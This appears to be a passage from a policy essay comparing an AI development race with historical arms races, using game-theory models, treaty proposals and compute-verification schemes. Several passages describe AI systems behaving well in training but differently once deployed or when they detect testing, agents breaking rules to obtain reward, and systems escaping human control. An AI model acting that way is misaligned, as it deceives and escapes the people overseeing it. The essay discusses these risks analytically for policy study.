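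That leaves nuclear weapons and perhaps a few others. Suppose people recognised three weapons beforehand as decisive, and someone built all three. Even if people built only half of such weapons in the long run, there would be a one in eight chance of that record. Three cases fit "always" very well, but they also fit "usually" and even "about half the time". The cases are also not independent, since the same two rivals built both the atomic and hydrogen bombs within a few years of each other.

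The narrower claim also assumes that makers could control what they build. Grace compares an AI likely to destroy the world to a machine that squirts dirt in its owner's eyes, which nobody has any reason to make. She acknowledges that people might still build such an AI by mistake. European leaders before 1914 similarly misjudged their own weapons.

### Skills that disappear

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi argue that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense "have been uninvented". In their account, instructions and equations contain only part of what designers know. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and pass on by working together. Without it, anyone who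 wanted the weapons again would have to do something closer to inventing them than to copying them. This argument challenges the common view that restraint cannot last because nobody can uninvent a weapon.

The Manhattan Project is one example that two sociologists discuss in The Independent. Its physicists expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. One of them, Eugene Wigner, even advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The sociologists report that the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

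American engineers ran into the same difficulty in the 2000s, when they needed more of a secret warhead material known as Fogbank. The old plant had closed, few records survived, and most of the people who had made it had left. The engineers rebuilt the process, but it did not work properly at first. They eventually found that modern purification was removing an essential impurity that the original makers had relied on without knowing it.

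An experiment at the Livermore laboratory in the 1960s supports the opposite view. Its managers wanted to know whether a few capable physicists could design a credible bomb without secret information. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the managers deliberately chose three young researchers who knew nothing about the subject. Within about three years the group had a design that experts thought would probably work. The three never had to make plutonium, shape the metal or test the result, the steps where tacit skill matters most. But they knew that a bomb was possible, and every later designer will have that advantage too.

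Loss of skill is therefore more likely to lengthen a breakout than to prevent one. The delay can still help by giving other countries more time to notice and respond. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with dismantling the materials and institutions that support the weapons. In the earlier calculation, the yearly chance that someone returns to a weapon may fall as its designers retire.

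The argument applies less well to software. A warhead's blueprint is useless to someone without the skill and materials to build it, but a finished AI model is a file, and a copy works as well as the original on suitable computers. Those who copy it do not need to understand how its makers trained it.

Creating a better model, however, still depends partly on scarce human skill. Drago reports that Meta offered one AI researcher $1 billion and had to raise the offer to $1.5 billion before the researcher agreed to join. Some of that skill might fade during a long halt, as it would among weapons designers. But if AI systems learn to do the same research themselves, anyone with a copy of one would have much of that skill too.

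## How a race to build AI differs from an arms race

The history of weapons is a guide to AI only as far as AI resembles weapons. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2026) compared AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight features, such as how easily rivals can check compliance, and judged AI harder to restrain on most of them. The ratings are his own judgements, and they leave out the danger a technology poses to whoever builds it, which he discusses separately. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) also think AI differs from nuclear weapons more than it resembles them. The table below combines features from both comparisons with some from the weapons cases.

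| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Chemical and biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian profit | Some, from nuclear power | Large for chemicals and medicines, none for the weapons | Very large, and from the same systems |
| Reputation | Both stigma and prestige | Strong stigma | Mostly prestige |
| Line between peaceful and military use | Fairly clear | Blurred | Almost none |
| Copying | Slow and expensive | Easier, especially for germs | Almost free for anyone who has the file |
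| Counting | Satellites can see silos and large plants | Stocks are easy to hide | Ability is hard to measure |
| Scarce ingredients | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Few | Advanced chips |
| Leading developers | Nine states | Many states could make them | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| Danger to the builder | Accidents and retaliation | Germs can infect the user's own side | The system itself may escape control |

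### Features that make restraint harder

Missile contractors profited from the Cold War, but governments were their only customers, so a government could end a programme by cancelling its order. AI developers sell similar systems to the public, companies and armed forces. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two. To stop AI development, a government would have to ban companies from making something customers want. Dasdan adds that commercial and military motives reinforce each other. If governments settled their military rivalry or companies agreed to slow down, the other motive would still drive development.

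Prestige also makes AI harder to restrain than some weapons. Few governments would boast about a new nerve gas, but a company that releases the most capable model attracts investors and staff. This could change, since nuclear power was also prestigious before public opposition held it back.

AI also lacks the fairly clear line between peaceful and military use that nuclear technology has. The United States supplies nuclear fuel and technology to nearly 50 countries under agreements meant to keep them from making bomb material. France extracts plutonium for ordinary power stations, so the division between civil and military nuclear work is a little less sharp than Klyman and Piliero say. But an AI model that helps chemists find new medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

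Once a developer releases a model openly, nobody can recall the copies. Many models one generation behind the best are free to download, and users can cheaply remove the safety restrictions with a little extra training. Easy copying makes it hard to restrain the spread of existing models, but it matters less for restraining the development of new ones, which must be trained before anyone can copy them.

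AI capabilities are also hard to measure. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that a government can count its rival's ships and tanks, but can hardly tell whose drone software is better without fighting. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that two states could therefore go to war with each expecting to win. Satellite photographs of launch sites helped to disprove the missile gap, but a photograph of a data centre shows its size and not what the models inside can do.

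### Features that make restraint easier

Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, which only a few countries can make. Klyman and Piliero compare these chips to enriched uranium. They estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. This advantage will probably shrink, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips.

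Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at most intellectual tasks. But only a handful of organisations can afford to train the most capable models. An agreement among them could therefore slow progress on those models, although it would do less about the many developers behind them.

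Danger to the builder is the feature with the fewest precedents. Germ weapons are a partial precedent, because they can infect the side that uses them. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives this as one possible reason armies have rarely used them. The paper also describes Edward Teller's fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the Earth's atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, and the Manhattan Project went ahead with its test.

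A superintelligence might pursue goals its makers did not intend. Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards an AI system for what it does, but its reasons remain largely unknown. A system could behave well in training and differently afterwards, especially if it can tell when people are testing it. They cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that AI systems already break rules to get a reward. Researchers still disagree about how likely a superintelligence would be to escape control, but if it did, the government or company that built it would not have gained a weapon.

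### When the AI may be the winner

In an ordinary arms race, one side can hope to win by getting ahead. Katja Grace argued in Time in 2023 that with AI "the winner may be advanced AI itself", which could make rushing a losing strategy. She compared the race to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob might run, and that it would be better to run first because Bob is clumsier.

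The prisoner's dilemma described earlier can show how much difference this makes. Suppose a disaster would be worth −6 to both sides, whoever caused it. Suppose also that the chance of one is 15 percent if one side builds and 20 percent if both do. A side that builds alone then gets, on average,

0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × (−6) = 2.5

and the other results follow in the same way.

| Result for one side | Payoff without a disaster | Chance of a disaster | Average payoff |
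|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both refrain | 3 | 0% | 3 |
| It builds alone | 4 | 15% | 2.5 |
| Both build | 2 | 20% | 0.4 |
| It refrains alone | 1 | 15% | −0.05 |

Building alone is now worse than mutual restraint, so a side that trusts its rival does better by refraining. A side that expects its rival to build still does slightly better by building. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. If p is the probability that the other side refrains, refraining pays when

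3p − 0.05(1 − p) > 2.5p + 0.4(1 − p)

which means that p must be above about 47 percent. In the prisoner's dilemma no amount of trust would have been enough.

The result depends on how large the risk is, or rather on how large leaders think it is.

| Risk if one builds | Risk if both build | Build alone | Both build | Refrain alone | Best choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 3% | 4% | 3.7 | 1.68 | 0.79 | Build, whatever the other does |
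| 15% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.4 | −0.05 | Do what the other does |
| 30% | 40% | 1.0 | −1.2 | −1.1 | Refrain, whatever the other does |

With these payoffs, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again if leaders put the risk of disaster from a single builder below 10 percent. In a 2022 survey of more than 550 AI researchers, Grace found that nearly half saw at least a 10 percent chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that matches people. The two figures match only by coincidence, because the value of −6 for a disaster is arbitrary. If the value were −96, building alone would look attractive only when the risk was below 1 percent.

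Leaders may also disagree about the risk. Suppose one government believes the figures in the top row of the table and its rival believes those in the middle row. The first government is more confident and will build whatever its rival does. The rival knows this, so it will build too, even though it expects to get only 0.4, compared with 3 if both held back. One overconfident leader is enough to start the race, so persuading only the more worried side of the danger achieves little.

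Fear of defeat has a similar effect. If a state that refrains alone would lose its independence, so that refraining alone has a payoff of −5 even without a disaster, the trust it needs rises from 47 to about 92 percent. Most of the argument about whether to race is in effect about this number.

In her 2022 essay on slowing down AI, Grace also tried a richer model, in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one example, unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the opponent spends everything on speed. The other side still does best to spend everything on safety, even though it then has no chance of finishing first. Half the benefit of its safety work passes to the opponent, and making the opponent's AI much safer is worth more than a chance of winning with unsafe AI. Grace says her models are flawed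 in many ways, and this result depends heavily on the opponent using the other side's safety research.

### How much safety a racer gives up

Most developers will take some precautions and not others, so several researchers have modelled how much safety a racer would sacrifice for speed. The best-known attempt is Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model works like this:

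- Each of n teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team's own success is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

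The simplest case is one where no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than letting a rival win, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is extra danger if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n, so the cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal, at

s = μ / (en)

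or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. The teams therefore take more risks when there are more of them, when they dislike each other more, and when skill matters less compared with cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability, and when all teams know each other's. The figures below come from putting numbers into their formulas.

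| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Risk if nobody knows anything | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all know everything |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model of an AI race, disaster is least likely when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own safety to stay in front. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. At full enmity, which is set at 1, a lead of 0.3 means a 70 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts this to 40 percent.

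These percentages are high because the model assumes a team can trade safety for speed at a fixed rate. Nobody knows the real rate, and some safety work may even make a system more useful, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, which leaves no room for luck.

Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, its chance of winning is

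P = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive the race is. When m is 1, a state ahead by 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time. When m is 10, it wins 88 percent of the time.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety greatly improves the chance of winning. The effect of openness also depends on how decisive the race is, which the model measures as m. Rivals may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are almost level and sacrifice as much safety as they can. In one simulation, openness reduced the risk when m was below 6 and increased it above that. Risk also rises when the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster, and when one of the states is less concerned about disasters. Emery-Xu and colleagues think autocracies may be less concerned, and find that a democracy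 facing such a rival would lower its own safety standards.

They illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, both sides knew the space race was close, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months. Their example of a race without good information is the missile gap, when the Americans wrongly thought they were behind. The cases fit the theory but are a weak test of it, since the researchers chose them as illustrations. In the missile programme, the Americans' mistake was also mainly to build too many weapons, rather than to build them carelessly.

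There is some direct evidence that falling behind makes people reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while racing an opponent. They responded to the opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The size of the effect may not carry over to governments and companies, which have much more at stake but also have advisers and laws to restrain them.

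Another model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is more reassuring about weak laggards. In it, a state that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, avoids the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This model and the experiment could both be right if states give up when they are hopelessly behind and take risks when they still have a chance.

The models by Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. both treat the racers and their capabilities as fixed, and leave out agreements. *The IAEA Solution* models an agreement that neither side would want to break, in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that gives up the dangerous technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar bargain, in which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology.

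In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues advised policymakers not to give in to hype about AI, since many experts thought human-level systems were decades away. Forecasts have become much shorter since then. The paper's argument suggests that shorter forecasts are dangerous even if they are wrong, because leaders who expect the race to end soon will see it as more decisive and take more risks.

### The case for staying ahead

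Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but set out the case for it carefully. It has four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- A state that controls it while its rivals do not could dominate them completely, which writers on the subject call a decisive strategic advantage.
- A great deal depends on which state that is.
- A rival is racing already, or soon will be.

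Someone who accepts all four can grant that AI is dangerous and still want to develop it quickly. Supporters add that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, and that delay would postpone these benefits. They also argue that slowing AI down would slow safety research, because researchers can learn to control advanced systems only by studying them and may need to use those systems in the work.

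Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world would be at stake. His answer to the safety problem was that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He thought the United States could use part of its lead to work on safety at the critical moment, then negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

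The race models partly support him. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader far enough ahead takes no risks. But a narrow lead is the most dangerous position in that model, and the American lead is probably narrow. In October 2025, Scharre put the gap between leading American and Chinese developers at perhaps six to twelve months. Trying to widen the lead means going faster in the meantime, and nobody can be sure in advance that the lead will become large enough to be safe.

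American officials have used similar language. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 plan for AI, and the president has said that whoever wins AI wins. These statements show that officials want to stay ahead, but leave unclear what winning would mean. An official could mean building superintelligence first, or just selling more chips and software than China.

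The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues instead that developing AGI faster could make relations between states more stable. Rendall and colleagues list her among several writers who think AI could reduce leaders' misperception and miscalculation. Better information might have prevented the missile gap. But it would help only if both sides trusted their systems, and a sudden advantage for one side could alarm the other long before it made anything clearer.

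### The case against racing

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: the United States might lose it, it might lead to war, or people might lose control of AI altogether.

American writers usually discuss the race as if their own country would win, which makes the danger of losing easy to overlook. Even a winner might not gain much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that domination may require a very large lead, not just a slightly better model. Rivals can steal models, learn from their outputs or sabotage a data centre. On a common five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are at level two or three, while stopping the most determined states would take level five.

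A race could lead to war in several ways. It would push armed forces to automate decisions, leaving people less time to think in a crisis. A government might also fear that its rival's AI could soon find its nuclear submarines or stop its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect these weapons even against superintelligence, but a frightened government might attack before finding out whether he is right. A race would also make the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because China claims the island and most advanced chips come from there.

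Rendall and colleagues don't think an attack to stop a rival's AI programme is likely at present. Leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hardly risk nuclear war over what looks like harmless software development. But leaders who don't believe in superintelligence will also do little to prevent it from escaping control.

Racing makes loss of control more likely mainly by giving researchers less time to study AI systems. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of ability before more capable ones replace them. Racing also makes safety tests less useful, because a test that finds a system dangerous helps only if its developer is then willing to stop.

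This is a good answer to the claim that safety research needs advanced AI. Researchers may well need each new generation of systems, but they also need time to study it. Safety research also would not solve every problem. A perfectly obedient AGI could still help a dictator, and Rendall and colleagues note that the dictator might be American.

Their other objections to Aschenbrenner are also strong. His plan requires China not to attack while the United States approaches a decisive advantage, and then to accept American terms. It also requires the American government to use its lead to work on safety. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later became Meta's chief AI officer, warned in 2025 that officials in a race might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. York's history of multiple warheads suggests that each new step can easily seem necessary.

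Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less convincing when they put their case in numbers. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and refraining alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the danger, and racing alone to 3 because it is doubtful that the winner would achieve domination. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, a state never does worse by racing than by refraining, and it does better if its rival races. To make restraint the better choice for a state that trusts its rival to refrain, they would also have to count the danger of racing alone, as the earlier example does.

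Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They argue that no government ever faces that situation, because its own actions affect its rival's. A government can also threaten its rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that the great powers deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but if projects became hard to sabotage with software, missiles would be the only way left to do it.

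### Is anyone racing to superintelligence?

Scharre rejects the term "arms race" for military AI. Academics use it when two rivals drive each other to unusually high military spending. A *Bloomberg* count, a couple of years old when he spoke in October 2025, put AI at about 1 percent of the American defence budget. "That's not even a priority," he told Rodriguez. He sees a competition over which armed forces can make good use of AI. If the American military is five years behind the best commercial systems, it gains little from a company being a few months ahead.

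He is probably right about military budgets, at least as they stood then. But companies pay for most frontier AI, so a race could happen without showing up in defence spending. Companies also have their own reasons to hurry. Grace observes that whether Meta beats Microsoft hardly matters to most people, though it matters a great deal to the two companies' investors and researchers.

China's aims are harder to establish. Rendall and colleagues conclude that, at least in public, China is not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They rely largely on other researchers, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who judged that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, which have an interest in lighter regulation,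 much as the US Air Force had an interest in the missile gap.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to other signs that there was no race to AGI in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were giving away many leading models. A state that thought AGI would decide the future would be unlikely to let its companies publish their best work. The American government has also been inconsistent, repeatedly loosening its controls on chip exports and allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

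None of this proves that China will hold back. The evidence is mostly public and could miss a secret programme, as the Soviet Union hid a huge germ weapons programme for years. *NBC News* reported in October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Chinese companies might also reach superintelligence without aiming at it, if China competes hard for customers and military advantage. The evidence shows at most that a Chinese race to superintelligence is unproven, and American advocates of racing need much more than that to make their case.

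A mistaken belief about China could still start a race. Suppose American officials think there is only a 40 percent chance that China will refrain. With the stag hunt payoffs above, they will build, because refraining makes sense for them only if that chance is at least 47 percent. Chinese officials who see this will be better off building too, even if they had not planned to. The Americans would then take the Chinese programme as proof that they had been right about China.

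## What a verified halt to AI development would require

An agreement could prevent mistakes like this only if each government could check for itself that the other had stopped. Weapons inspectors have done best with things that are large, few and hard to hide, and the chips used to train frontier AI fit that description fairly well. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers, inspectors can measure training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into creating an AI model, and only a few companies have large amounts of computing power. Ideas are much harder to inspect, so the designers of a halt must also decide what to do about research.

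### A treaty in draft

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders expect that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a proposed treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. People could keep using existing systems.

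The treaty would limit training compute, counted in arithmetic operations:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

Developers could add at most 10²³ operations of further training to an existing model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the proposed maximum of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limits below existing models because better methods produce more capable models from the same compute each year, and because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. They call their figures best guesses.

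Before a training run in the middle band, a developer would hand over its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would check that the code used only methods on an approved list, and both would then have to approve the run in writing. Officials could stop the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

A developer could evade these limits by training in secret, so the treaty would also control chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and can together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At half that speed, they would take about four years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations, but only two weeks to reach 10²². A single cluster of this size is therefore too slow for a secret run above the upper limit, while the lower limit depends much more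 on people obeying the law.

Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and spying. New chips are easier to track because only a few factories make them. Most are made in Taiwan, and China's claim to the island would make it very hard for Taiwan to sign such a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency even though it is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

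Inspectors would then have to tell whether the chips in a monitored data centre were training a new model or running an old one. At first they would need constant physical access, but later they might be able to rely on devices that restrict the flow of data between groups of chips. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a small group can run a finished model, so the devices would block training and leave ordinary use mostly unaffected. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments in which such restrictions separated training from ordinary use. These results are early, and a real device would have to withstand tampering by a government that owned the building it was in.

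The most controversial part is a ban on research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues say they dislike the ban but consider it necessary, because AI improves through better algorithms as well as more compute. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold. Scher's team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, so officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

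Verification is weakest at detecting research. A government that sends chips to a secret site has to explain where they went, but a few dozen researchers with a new idea might leave no comparable evidence. Interviews with researchers also work only while people, rather than AI systems, do the research.

A council would oversee the treaty. The United States and China would be its first members, and each would have a veto. Members would deny other states AI chips and the machines to make them. A state that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions, and other members could then disrupt its projects by whatever means they had. Scher and colleagues judged in November 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They also said the political will did not exist and proposed starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information.

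### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different proposal, *AI 2040*. It is a year-by-year story of what the group thinks governments should do, which it calls Plan A. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in the late 2020s and let AI improve at a controlled pace. They halt in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

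| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| When the halt begins | At once | In the mid-2030s, after a slowdown |
| How long it lasts | Possibly decades | About five years, or longer if safety requires it |
| Research | A ban on work that makes general AI more capable | Companies publish their research, and regulators forbid the use of dangerous methods |
| Regulation | A joint body sets limits for everyone | Each country regulates its own companies while others check |
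| If the agreement fails | Existing and new chips remain | Countries destroy the data centres built since the deal |

Both plans depend on finding the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of them. Each government would then let the other's auditors into its data centres. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

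If the world had 20 million advanced chips, the missing 1.5 percent would be 300,000, which may be more than developers need to train a frontier model. According to the plan, a secret project of that size would still take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate assumes that most algorithmic improvements would not reach the project. The assumption is hard to reconcile with a rule that companies publish their research, even if regulators stop law-abiding companies from using the most dangerous methods.

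The two groups disagree most about whether AI can help make AI safe. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could learn within a decade how to give a superintelligence the goals they intend, but he thinks huge numbers of expert-level AI systems might do so in a few years. These systems would run in guarded data centres, with outside connections so slow that copying one out would take decades, and AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor them. Scher and colleagues object that early systems might not be able to solve the problem, and that more capable ones might be too dangerous to trust with it.

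If Kokotajlo is right, halting now would give up the best research tool available. But Plan A would halt too late if Scher and colleagues are right, because the dangerous systems would already have been built. Kokotajlo gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and even if it does happen, he puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent.

### How governments could lose the option

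Many governments would prefer to wait until the danger is clearer. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) asks whether they would still be able to stop AI by then. (Barnett, who helped write the draft treaty, is not the Barnett at Mechanize who argues that the future of AI is already decided.) He describes 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily they could undo each one.

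| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Owners defeat the monitoring |
| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new methods, including models that gain ability by running for longer | Training across many small sites; failure of research limits | |
| Dangerous models | Someone builds one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can survive on its own | | |
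| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; changes in the balance of power | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

The first column contains no political obstacles. Voters can change their minds and governments can accept inspectors they once refused, but nobody can make a widely known algorithm secret again. This is a good argument against waiting for perfect political conditions, since technical conditions may get permanently worse in the meantime.

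Better algorithms can defeat a limit on chips even if inspectors do their job perfectly. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a training run needs 10,000 chips today, the number needed for the same result after t years at the lower rate is

10,000 / 3ᵗ

| Years from now | Chips needed at 3-fold a year | Chips needed at 60-fold a year |
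|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3,333 | 167 |
| 2 | 1,111 | 3 |
| 5 | 41 | Fewer than 1 |

The run would fit within the draft treaty's 16-chip allowance in just under six years at the lower rate, or about 19 months at the higher rate. The calculation assumes that progress is steady and nobody restricts research, so it shows why the draft treaty includes a research ban but does not predict what would happen under one.

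Dangerous models are hard to eliminate once they have been trained. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, roughly the capacity of an ordinary hard drive. Training also produces many copies on many chips, so a government that had deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. Inspectors would then have to watch everyone who could run the model, including people with very small clusters.

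Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can automate enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor. A halt that came after such a model was built would have to restrict its use too, which is a problem for any plan that leaves existing systems in use. He thinks nobody will know exactly when the first such model exists, so he recommends acting early. Governments could track chips, keep chip production concentrated and have small users rent computing power instead of buying their own. These steps would be useful even to a government that never wanted a halt.

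### How long an agreement could last

Suppose both countries halt and the one that is behind secretly starts again. The leader's response window is the time it has to notice and restart before it loses its lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan modelled how this window would change during a halt.

In Gan's model, a follower makes progress through its own research and by learning from the leader. When the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to learn, so it takes longer to catch up than the size of the lead suggests. In the simplest version, the catch-up time T is

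T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u)

where δ is the share of the remaining gap that learning from the leader closes each month, and u is how much faster the follower was gaining from the leader than from its own research when the leader stopped. If u is about 3.9, a follower that was six months behind needs 12 months. If it relied entirely on its own research, it would need six, which is also roughly how long Scher and colleagues expect an American halt to last before a Chinese company catches up.

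Gan took both the 12-month figure and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, then worked backwards to find that 81 percent of the follower's initial progress must come from the leader. Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first, partly because he thinks slowing them would slow China too. Gan's model fits that view but is not independent evidence for it.

The response window shrinks if compute keeps growing. A secret project that starts two years into a halt has more chips than one that starts on the first day, so it covers the same gap faster. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed at a given level of AI doubles every year.

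He then asks how much monitoring would make cheating unattractive. Each country gets 2.5 if both halt, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats successfully and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. If inspectors would discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and the window lasts w months, the chance that a cheat escapes discovery in time is e^(−mw). A cheat who is caught ends up in a race. Honesty pays if

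1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

which means that mw must be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and the benefit of avoiding a race is 1.5, so neither will pay for more than 0.056 discoveries a month. The window therefore has to be at least 6.89 months.

| Months into the halt | Response window (months) | Discoveries needed per month | Will both pay? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
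| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

Cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9 of the planned 36-month halt. If both countries also do the same verified safety research, cooperating becomes safer and more attractive, and it can be sustained until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, when too little time remains for a country that cheats to catch up. Doubling the cost prevents an agreement from the start. If the leading country needs two months to restart its work, cooperation can be sustained only until month 10.9.

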